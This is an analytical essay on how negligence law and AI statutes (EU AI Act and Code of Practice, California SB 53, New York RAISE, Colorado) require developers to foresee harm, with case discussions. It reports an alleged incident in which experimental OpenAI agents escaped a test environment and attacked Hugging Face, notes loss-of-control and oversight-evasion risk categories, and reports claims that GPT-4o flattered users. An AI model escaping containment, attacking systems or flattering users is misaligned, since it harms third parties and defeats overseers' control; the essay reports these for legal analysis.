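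A developer can't excuse its failure to look for a risk just by showing that its competitors didn't look either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a storm sank the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed weather reports that would have sent them into harbour. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. The missing precaution was a tool of foresight, since a radio could warn a captain of a coming storm, much as a test before release can show a developer how its agent will fail.

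Choi draws similar limits for AI. A developer can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know about a common technique, and following industry standards won't protect it if the whole industry takes too few precautions. But it doesn't have to use research that is not yet well established in practice, which matters in a young field. A developer may fall below the standard if it doesn't test its system by attacking it, since that is common practice, but a jury could hardly blame it for not using a forecasting method that one university group published last month.

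Victims could also lose the protection that *The T.J. Hooper* gives them. Courts judge doctors and lawyers mainly by the customs of their profession, and Choi suggests that this standard may suit AI developers better, because their methods change quickly and experts disagree about them. The standard would force experts to testify about what developers actually do, and it would still rule out obviously unacceptable practices. But if developers customarily released agents without estimating the likelihood of harm, a developer that made no estimate would probably meet the standard.

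### Abungu's case against the "black box" excuse

Some scholars think that advanced AI undermines this approach. Abungu sets out their reasoning without much sympathy. Yavar Bathaee, for example, points out that AI systems can find patterns no human can visualise and reach solutions nobody expected. On this view, if the people who built a system cannot foresee what it will do, a court can hardly expect a reasonable person to.

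Abungu replies that developers made their systems unpredictable. Engineers always make decisions about which parts of a problem to leave out of a design, which he calls "abstraction choices". The designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and leaves out where the beans come from. Developers of modern AI leave out much more. They choose the transformer, a design with billions of interacting parameters, because it performs well, and they let training determine how those parameters produce an answer. In reinforcement learning, they specify what counts as success and let the system find its own way to achieve it. These choices make the systems more accurate and autonomous, but developers give up the ability to explain or predict each decision. Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let them use that inability as a defence.

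He therefore proposes a three-part reform. It covers only claims against developers for personal injuries caused by agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no supervision.

- Where the law on foreseeability already helps plaintiffs, as in Oregon, where courts in effect presume a duty, judges should leave it alone.
- Where judges examine the facts closely before they recognise a duty, they should use a broad category instead. Any personal injury from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of an agent would count as foreseeable. (Misalignment means that the agent's behaviour conflicts with what people intended.)
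- Juries should continue to examine the facts in detail when they decide breach and proximate cause.

Under current law, a New York court might dismiss the claim in the hospital case because no reasonable developer could have anticipated that particular scheduling error. Under the reform, the family would only have to show that the agent malfunctioned and a patient died. In states such as Iowa, where courts presume a duty but may set it aside for policy reasons, the developer could no longer avoid that duty by arguing that AI is valuable to medicine. Abungu would accept only extraordinary reasons, such as national security.

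The developer could still tell the jury that it took reasonable care or that nobody could have predicted the chain of events. The reform therefore doesn't settle how much detail a developer must foresee. It moves most of that argument from the judge to the jury, which will have heard what the developer tested and knew. The reform wouldn't help the firm that lost money through the invoice agent, because Abungu excludes purely financial losses. Courts often reject negligence claims for such losses anyway, so the firm would probably have to rely on its contract with the developer.

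The legal scholars Esper and Keating object to removing foreseeability from the question of duty. They argue that people cannot take precautions against a harm they cannot foresee, so making them pay won't make anyone safer. Abungu answers that courts would still consider foreseeability later, that compensation has value in itself, and that the threat of liability might encourage safer designs. His point about design is the strongest, because a developer that can't predict which mistake its scheduling agent will make can still require a doctor to approve any delay to urgent surgery.

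### Was a more predictable system available?

Abungu's argument is most persuasive if developers could have built something equally capable and easier to predict, but his evidence doesn't show that they could. His alternatives include simple decision trees, systems that follow written rules, and small neural networks, and he concedes that developers often reject them because they are less accurate or harder to scale. None of them could read a stranger's email, work out what the sender wants and carry out the task. Abungu also writes that the choices that make agents opaque are the reason the technology works as it does, and that its risks are inseparable from its benefits. If so, a developer of general-purpose agents could not have chosen a predictable version.

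History also counts against the premise. Researchers spent decades trying to encode everything AI systems needed to know as explicit rules. Rane recalls in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that this failed because the real world contains too many situations that nobody thought to write down. Systems that learn from data replaced rule-based ones because they handle such situations better, but they are also harder to predict. A related objection is that opacity comes from the technology's complexity and not from anyone's choice. Abungu replies that more reflective design could "significantly reduce" the opacity, but he doesn't point to a capable agent built this way.

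Conventional software is a more plausible alternative to an autonomous agent for narrow tasks. It can schedule operating rooms under a written rule that no urgent heart patient moves down the list without a doctor's approval. It might use the rooms a little less efficiently, but a court could reasonably ask why the hospital needed an agent. That question concerns the use of the agent as much as its design, and the hospital may be a better defendant than the company that trained the model.

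Abungu's argument doesn't need the claim about alternatives. A developer knows that its agent will sometimes behave unpredictably, and it still decides whether to release the agent, what the agent may do without permission, and how long to test it. Those choices justify a duty of care even if a more predictable agent doesn't exist. They don't show that the developer breached that duty, since releasing a useful but unpredictable agent under strict limits may be reasonable.

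### Rane's presumptions

Rane is more concerned with getting developers to look for harm. People predict one another's behaviour well because they share bodies, experiences and common sense, and they wrongly apply the same instincts to machines that sound human. She describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk. Human drivers know that people do this, but the car's software made no allowance for it. In what Rane calls the foreseeability paradox, ordinary people can't be expected to anticipate such failures, while developers could discover many of them with enough time and money but have little incentive to try.

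Her remedy is a set of presumptions, which are conclusions that regulators and courts draw unless a developer disproves them. Regulators would presume that people will mistakenly credit AI systems with human qualities, and that developers need incentives to test for dangers and share what they find. Courts would presume that AI behaves differently from people and less predictably, and that nobody should use it for decisions that carry a significant possibility of harm to humans.

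A developer could rebut the presumptions with four kinds of evidence:

- published analyses of the full range of the model's behaviour, including the ways it is likely to fail;
- tests by independent third parties on a representative sample of real uses, with the bad results left in;
- the data and code behind those tests, so that others can check them, in confidence if they contain trade secrets;
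- a review process for each new use of the model. Rane's example is a tool that its makers built for bail decisions and later sold for use in sentencing.

Under these rules, developers could use their work on foresight as a defence. Ordinary negligence law requires the injured person to prove that a reasonable developer would have foreseen the harm, and a company that tested nothing has no damaging records to hand over, which is the problem Ramakrishnan identified. Under Rane's proposal, the court would instead assume that the agent was dangerously unpredictable and that its developer knew this. A company with no tests would have no evidence to offer in reply. In the invoice example, Developer A could produce the results of its attacks on the agent, although it would still need outside testers, while Developer B would have no defence. Rane says that companies which investigate and publish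 would be "more protected from litigation risk", while the others would be fully exposed.

Courts have shifted the burden of proof in a similar way before. Abungu cites a California case from 1970 about a father and son who drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. A lifeguard might have saved them, and could also have said how they died. Since the motel's failure to provide one had left the family without a witness, the court made the motel prove that this failure had not caused the deaths. A developer that runs no tests likewise deprives its victims of evidence.

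Rane's scheme has several weaknesses. She doesn't explain what happens when honest tests reveal a serious danger and the company releases the system anyway, so the results could still count against the company. She suggests that a self-driving car company might reduce its responsibility for later accidents by publishing evidence that its cars have trouble with pedestrians, because the public could then better foresee the danger. That makes some sense for a buyer who reads the evidence and accepts the risk, but pedestrians don't accept the risk by crossing the road. Nobody can publish the full range of behaviour of a model that millions of people use for different purposes, so courts would have to decide how much testing is enough. The presumption against AI in dangerous settings also doesn't account for how dangerous people are in the same role, so it would apply even to a self-driving system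 that killed fewer pedestrians than human drivers do.

Rane also claims, incorrectly, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no tests of how their systems could go wrong. OpenAI, for one, publishes "system cards" that report the results of safety tests, and the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* have already used one against the company.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over their son's suicide. Their argument depends on how broadly the harm is described. The parents call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and deny that it was an unforeseen edge case (Fortune, 2025). Those choices include making GPT-4o behave like a person and letting it flatter users.

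The complaint also criticizes how OpenAI looked for dangers. It alleges that the safety evaluation shrank to a week because Altman moved the release of GPT-4o up to 13 May 2024, one day before Google launched a competing Gemini model, according to PPC Land. The Los Angeles Times (2025) quotes the complaint as saying the earlier date "made proper safety testing impossible". Tech Policy Press reports that Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who wanted more time to attack the model to find its weaknesses. The family expects to prove that OpenAI's own safety team objected to the release, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which supports the lawsuit. A later suit, the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), repeats the one-week allegation and quotes an employee as saying that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

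A shortened schedule doesn't prove negligence by itself, because a short test can be adequate and more time might not reveal the danger. The family has a more useful allegation about the kind of test. The complaint alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations, but that the system card for its later GPT-5 model suggests the company had tested safety almost entirely with single, isolated prompts. If so, the family can point to tests of long conversations as a specific omission and ask experts whether they would have revealed the danger. The family found this argument in a safety document that OpenAI had published, which illustrates why Ramakrishnan worries about incentives.

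Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, reports that OpenAI defends its testing and blames the death on Raine's misuse of ChatGPT. Even if a teenager in despair breaks the service's rules by repeatedly asking about suicide, a jury could find that a reasonable developer would have expected some teenagers to do so.

None of these allegations has reached a verdict. At the end of January 2026, a judge ordered that 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including Raine's, be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a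 service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would free the company from the stricter rules on defective products. The families' negligence claims, which raise the question of what OpenAI should have foreseen, don't depend on the answer.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union has settled the dispute over products with its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Victims must show that the product was defective and caused their injury, but they don't have to prove negligence. A court may order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

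Foresight still matters because a manufacturer has a defence if it can prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on sale or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. This is harder to prove than reasonable care because it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the company itself knew. Developer B could not use the defence for a weakness that security researchers had already described, even if reasonable firms of its size did not read their work. A company that runs its model on its own servers also has to keep up with new discoveries after release, because it still controls the product.

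The defence could still help a frontier developer whose system fails in a way that no existing test could reveal. A court would then have to decide whether the defect was impossible to find or whether nobody had tried to find it. The wording favours victims because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect. If a known method would have exposed it, the developer cannot rely on the defence, even if it never used that method. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product, so the law may vary by country. The directive also compensates only individuals, for harms such as injury, medically recognised psychological damage and damage to private property, so the firm that owned the invoice agent would again get nothing.

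English law currently gives the developers of general-purpose models more protection. Its no-fault rules for defective products generally cover AI only when it forms part of a physical product, so most victims without a contract would have to prove negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts with government backing, has published a non-binding statement on how English courts are likely to treat such claims. According to a law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from "unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses". People can use such a model in so many ways that it may be hard to show that any particular use was foreseeable.

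Abungu draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He thinks the developer of a general-purpose agent should expect many kinds of injury, and that victims shouldn't have to show that it expected the kind they suffered. The taskforce looks at each use separately, so the wider the range of uses, the less the developer has to foresee. The phrase "insufficiently tested" is also troubling, because if it covers uses that the model's developer neglected to test, the developer could reduce its duties by testing less. The phrase is reasonable if it refers only to cases like a hospital adopting a model without checking that it suited the task.

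The taskforce is stricter with companies that build a specific product. The developer of a tool that helps radiologists read scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to notice. That developer knows who will use its product and for what, so it has far fewer kinds of harm to anticipate. The taskforce also considers it "not impossible" that a court would hold a developer responsible for creating a source of danger if it released a model without suitable safeguards, knowing that misuse could cause certain kinds of harm. It expects such cases to be rare and compares the developer to a knife manufacturer. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because a misused AI model could do far more widespread damage than a knife.

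English courts may, however, help victims when a developer's failure to record or retain information leaves the cause of an injury uncertain. A court can draw inferences against the developer or treat the victim's evidence more generously.

### Only after an injury

Under all of these rules, risky conduct gives nobody a claim unless it causes an injury. Choi compares a careless developer to a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a traffic ticket, but no court will find him liable for negligence. Likewise, in a year without fraud, no plaintiff can make Developer B explain why it did no testing and made no predictions.

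Even when an injury occurs, the court's examination may come very late. Borel began working with asbestos in 1936, and the appeals court ruled in 1973, after he had died, on what the manufacturers should have tested.

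## What do AI laws and codes require developers to predict?

A regulator can question Developer B before anyone is hurt if the law gives it the power, unlike a court hearing a negligence claim. The European Union, California, New York and Colorado have each passed an AI law, and the EU also has a voluntary code for the most capable models. The laws and the code differ in which harms a developer must predict, what method it must use, who reads the result, and whether predicting badly breaks the law.

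### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act reserves its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, grades students or assesses borrowers. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage the system's risks throughout its life. *Article 9* of the Act lists four steps. The provider identifies the known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. It estimates the risks that may emerge from intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It evaluates any other risks that appear in data from systems already on the market. Then it adopts measures against the identified risks.

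Misuse means a use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Suppose a company sells software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. A busy recruiter may reject the bottom half without reading their applications, and a manager may run the current staff through the software to decide whom to dismiss. The company intended neither use, but anyone who knows how offices work could predict both, so the company has to consider them.

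The EU AI Act requires providers to predict more risks than they have to fix. According to *Recital 65*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, the instructions for use should describe the foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may lead to risks. Providers don't have to give the system extra training to deal with foreseeable misuse, although the recital encourages them to consider doing so. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving customers technical information.

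The Act leaves most of the method to the provider, but it requires tests against metrics and probability thresholds that the provider chose beforehand. The hiring company might decide, for example, that its software may wrongly reject no more than 2% of qualified applicants. This threshold is a standard of performance, not a forecast of harm, but setting it beforehand stops the company from choosing a convenient one after seeing the results. National authorities can demand the company's technical files, but in most cases the provider certifies its own compliance, so no outsider has to approve the files before the product goes on sale.

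Poor anticipation can itself be a breach. Whether a risk is reasonably foreseeable doesn't depend on what the provider thought of, so a company that followed a careful procedure but overlooked an obvious misuse has failed to identify a risk that Article 9 covers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rule works best against omissions. A company that lists the dismissal problem but wrongly calls it unlikely is harder to fault, because the Act contains no test of whether an estimate was accurate. Because the Act's requirements depend so much on what is reasonable and proportionate, Fabian Teichmann, a researcher at the London School of Economics, has proposed criteria for deciding how much they should demand in practice.

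No provider has to meet these duties yet. The EU postponed them in the AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

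The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models are already in force. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, and must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level. The definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so a provider can't limit its assessment to harms that have already happened.

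According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the main dangers the Commission expects these providers to address include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, models that escape human control, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can request documents, run its own evaluations and demand corrections. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The Commission may fine providers for negligent as well as intentional breaches, so a provider that assessed its risks carelessly can be fined even if it meant well.

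The AI Office used these powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. These topics mostly concern precautions and testing, but the Office could use the same power to ask how a company arrived at its estimates of harm, since it can demand any information it needs to check that the company assessed its systemic risks. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, and if its answers are insufficient, the Office may evaluate the model itself.

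### The EU Code of Practice, step by step

The Act contains little about how to assess a systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides a method in its chapter on safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this another way. Georgetown University's research centre CSET calls the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models against foreseeable harms.

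Every signatory must first consider four risks, whatever its model does: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also list other risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, taking into account incidents and near misses, experience with similar models, and information from the AI Office and other official bodies. It then examines the nature and sources of each listed risk and decides which are systemic. Companies therefore have more discretion over unfamiliar risks than over the four best-known ones.

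The Code requires signatories to develop scenarios for each systemic risk. A company whose model is good at finding software flaws might describe a small criminal gang using it to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must be "appropriate", and the company decides what that means.

The company next gathers evidence. Some of it isn't specific to the model, and for this the Code suggests sources such as literature reviews, incident databases, expert panels and interviews with people whom AI affects. The Code also suggests, but doesn't require, forecasting general trends in the efficiency of algorithms and in the use of computing power, data and energy. The rest comes from evaluating the model, and the evaluation must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

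Risk modelling turns each scenario into a path from the model to the harm. In the hospital case, the gang has to find a weakness, write code that exploits it, avoid detection, lock the hospital's files and collect the ransom. The evaluations may show that the model makes the first two steps much easier and hardly affects the last. Engineers can use this path to decide which step to block, and outsiders can use it to check whether the company left out a step.

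Finally, the company estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The Code accepts numbers, such as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, but also a matrix entry such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a single word such as "moderate". A company that writes "moderate" meets the formal requirement, but no outcome could prove its estimate wrong, whether hospitals suffer ten attacks in a year or none.

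The Code also requires a more definite prediction. Before a company puts a model on the EU market, it must have a safety framework that divides each major risk into tiers, mostly by what a model can do. For each risk with tiers, the company must estimate in the framework when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and forecasts made jointly with other companies. The company must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

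Suppose a company's best model has reached the second tier for cyber offence. In its framework, the company might estimate a 60% chance of having a third-tier model by the end of 2027. It will test its new models anyway, so within about a year it should be clear whether one has reached the third tier. Such forecasts are imperfect evidence of foresight, because the company defines the tiers and partly controls when it builds the next model. They are also about what a model will be able to do, and a company could be right about that while misjudging how much harm would follow. Even so, no other duty in these laws and codes requires a dated forecast.

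Companies are still working out how to make these forecasts. CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the signatories' taskforce, which the Commission runs, has discussed ways to combine companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has written an example framework under the Code, with a section for current forecasts and future work on them.

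The company gives the AI Office its full framework and, for each model, a report on how it identified, modelled and estimated the risks. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It publishes only summaries, and only as far as they are necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks.

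The Code requires a signatory's risk modelling and estimation to be at least "state of the art", so a signatory can fall short by using poor methods. A company that skipped the modelling, or used a method that its peers had abandoned, would struggle to defend itself. But a company that used good methods has kept its commitments even if its estimates turn out to be wrong. The Code doesn't require companies to compare their old estimates with what happened later.

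### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 (*Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must anticipate "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

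Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model could pose such a risk, how it responds, and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The law doesn't require scenarios, probabilities or any particular method. A developer must follow its own framework, so it is in breach if it commits to detailed forecasts there and doesn't make them. Committing to less therefore lowers its risk of a breach.

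*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Ziosi, one of the report's thirteen authors, helped lead the drafting of the EU Code. According to the report, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be as it implements the law. That decision will largely determine whether outsiders can judge a developer's foresight, because general principles give them little to check.

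Under California's SB 53, a large developer that releases a new model must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that developers who already disclose this in their system cards comply automatically. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, but they have to justify the redactions (*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*).

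SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so the exception depends on a developer's competence as well as its honesty. Suppose three companies each announce that their new model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, and all three are wrong. The first had test results showing the danger, so it was dishonest. The second sincerely believed the claim but had never tested the model, and a court could well find its statement unreasonable. The third had run the best available tests and found nothing, so the exception should protect it.

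This rule comes close to a legal test of foresight, but it covers only what a company chooses to say. If a developer writes "we take biological risks seriously", no one can show that the statement is false. A stated probability is also hard to prove false from a single event, just as one fraud didn't refute Developer A's 2%. The rule may therefore encourage vagueness, especially since a precise estimate creates some legal risk and the law doesn't require one.

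The penalty is small for companies of this size. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The EU's ceiling is 3% of annual turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

### The case over the Hugging Face attack

California has already accused a developer of ignoring a foreseeable danger, but under older laws. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew the models were dangerous and the environment was flawed. The title page cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

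The complaint alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. It also points out that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. On this account, OpenAI anticipated the general danger well but failed to act on it, which is closer to recklessness than to poor foresight. It may have misjudged the narrower question of whether these particular models could escape this particular environment. OpenAI replies that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that the lawsuit singles it out, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

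The case also shows the limits of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The attack came from internal testing, which the law covers, but nobody has reported anything close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A developer could forecast smaller escapes badly, or not at all, without misjudging a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, even though smaller escapes are useful evidence about larger ones. The complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general had served a subpoena in September. Even a state with a transparency law may therefore struggle to get the records it needs to judge what a company should have expected.

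### New York and Colorado

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The bill that passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have rejected the developer's judgement about the risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the law closer to California's, which contains no such ban. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must publish and follow a risk management framework. The amended law also follows California's in defining catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk, so the two states ask developers to anticipate much the same events.

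Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports penalties of $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The more important difference may be that the state's Department of Financial Services gets broad power to make and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. If that power extends to the content of frameworks, the department could ask for scenarios or numerical estimates without a new statute. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

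In May 2026, Colorado repealed a law that would have judged developers' foresight, weeks before it was due to take effect. The 2024 AI Act would have required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, such as a lending model that treats applicants unfairly because of their race. A developer that failed to anticipate an obvious form of discrimination could have broken the law before anyone sued over a denied loan.

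The replacement, SB 26-189, applies to technology that makes or materially influences important decisions about consumers. It keeps duties to disclose information and maintain records but drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. A developer that keeps the right documents and gives the right notices can now comply without predicting discrimination well.

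### Bills in Congress

Several federal proposals would change these duties, but Congress has passed none of them. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would stop states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Those duties make up most of the California and New York laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that, under a November summary from one of the bill's sponsors, more protective state laws would remain in force.

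A Senate draft goes further in judging developers. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care could let regulators ask what a reasonable developer would have anticipated, as courts do in negligence cases, but before anyone is injured. Its effect would depend on whether developers had a duty to look for dangers as well as to guard against them.

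Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require the government to do some of the predicting. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Department of Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The developer would have to test its models and submit to regular outside reviews, but if the evidence about a danger was thin, the uncertainty would favour the developer. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while Republicans hold the White House.

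### How the rules compare

| Instrument | What developers must anticipate | Required method | Who sees the result | Is poor anticipation a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Reasonably foreseeable risks and misuse | Continuous risk management; tests against preset thresholds | National authorities on request; customers, through instructions | Yes, if the provider misses a reasonably foreseeable risk |
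| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (in force) | Possible systemic risks at EU level | Model evaluations and risk assessment | AI Office | Yes, if the assessment is inadequate |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Four named risks, other systemic risks, and dates for reaching the next tier | Scenarios, modelling and estimates | AI Office; the public in summary | Poor methods are; a wrong estimate is not |
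| California SB 53 (in force) | Foreseeable and material catastrophic risks | The developer's own framework | The public; a state agency for internal use | Only through a broken framework or an unreasonable false statement |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | The developer's own framework, subject to state rules | The public and state regulators | Mainly through a broken framework |
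| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | No general duty to foresee discrimination | Disclosure and records | Consumers, customers and the attorney general | No |

The EU sets much stricter requirements for how developers predict risks than the American states do. Under the Code, a regulator can trace a developer's reasoning from a scenario to an estimate and object to a particular step, while in California a regulator can mostly check only whether the developer did what it had promised. None of these rules tests whether a developer's stated probabilities prove accurate over time. The AI Act's high-risk rules come closest to testing the predictions themselves, because regulators can use them to penalise a company for risks missing from its list, but they will not apply until the end of 2027.

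None of them would cover Developer B either, so it could release its agent in Brussels, San Francisco or New York without writing down anything that might go wrong. Paying invoices is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses or among the consumer decisions that Colorado regulates, and B hasn't trained a frontier model, because it built its agent on another company's model.

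## How can developers anticipate harm, and how well do the methods work?

A developer can ask people to imagine what might go wrong, trace one harm step by step, attack its own system, or extrapolate from test results to millions of uses. Researchers have better evidence about extrapolation than about imagination because they can check a statistical forecast against a count of what happened, while it may take years to learn whether an imagined scenario comes true.

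### Asking people to imagine harm

Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked people across the EU to write short stories about how generative AI could damage the news environment within five years. Each story had to be about 300 words long and include a setting, characters with motives, and a plot that led to harm. The writers first read an introduction to what the technology could and couldn't do. Each writer was paid £11, with a £2 bonus for the best tenth of the stories. Of the 156 stories, the researchers dropped 20 that were off topic and 17 that they suspected a chatbot had written. News consumers wrote 35 of the remaining 119, content creators such as journalists and copywriters wrote 41, and information technology workers wrote 43.

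The stories covered ten kinds of harm, including job losses, misinformation, polarisation and loss of trust, but the groups worried about different ones. Harm to people's well-being, such as addiction or harassment with fake images, was common in the consumers' stories and rare in the others. Content creators wrote more about the quality of journalism, and the few stories about security came mainly from the technologists. A company that asked only its own engineers might therefore have heard about hacking but very little about mental health.

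The study shows that a mixed group imagines a wider range of harms, but not that those harms are likely. The stories take place in 2028, so nobody knows yet how many are right. Many of them repeat fears that were already in the newspapers. The writers were mostly white and well educated. Stories also don't include probabilities, so they don't amount to foresight on their own.

The method has nevertheless identified at least one harm that later reached the courts. *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) collected stories about personal chatbots from 106 Americans, who this time were free to choose good or bad effects. About 38% described harm to individuals, including users who became isolated and too dependent on the chatbot. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over this kind of harm the following year. But 44% described benefits to individuals, and some of those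 stories were about depressed people who found comfort in a chatbot's company. A developer that read all the stories would have known to study dependence, but not whether chatbots would help more lonely people than they hurt.

Only one of the 106 writers imagined the birth rate falling as people withdrew into conversations with machines. A developer that asked 20 of them, chosen at random, would have had about a one-in-five chance of hearing that idea. Small workshops are likely to miss unusual harms for the same reason.

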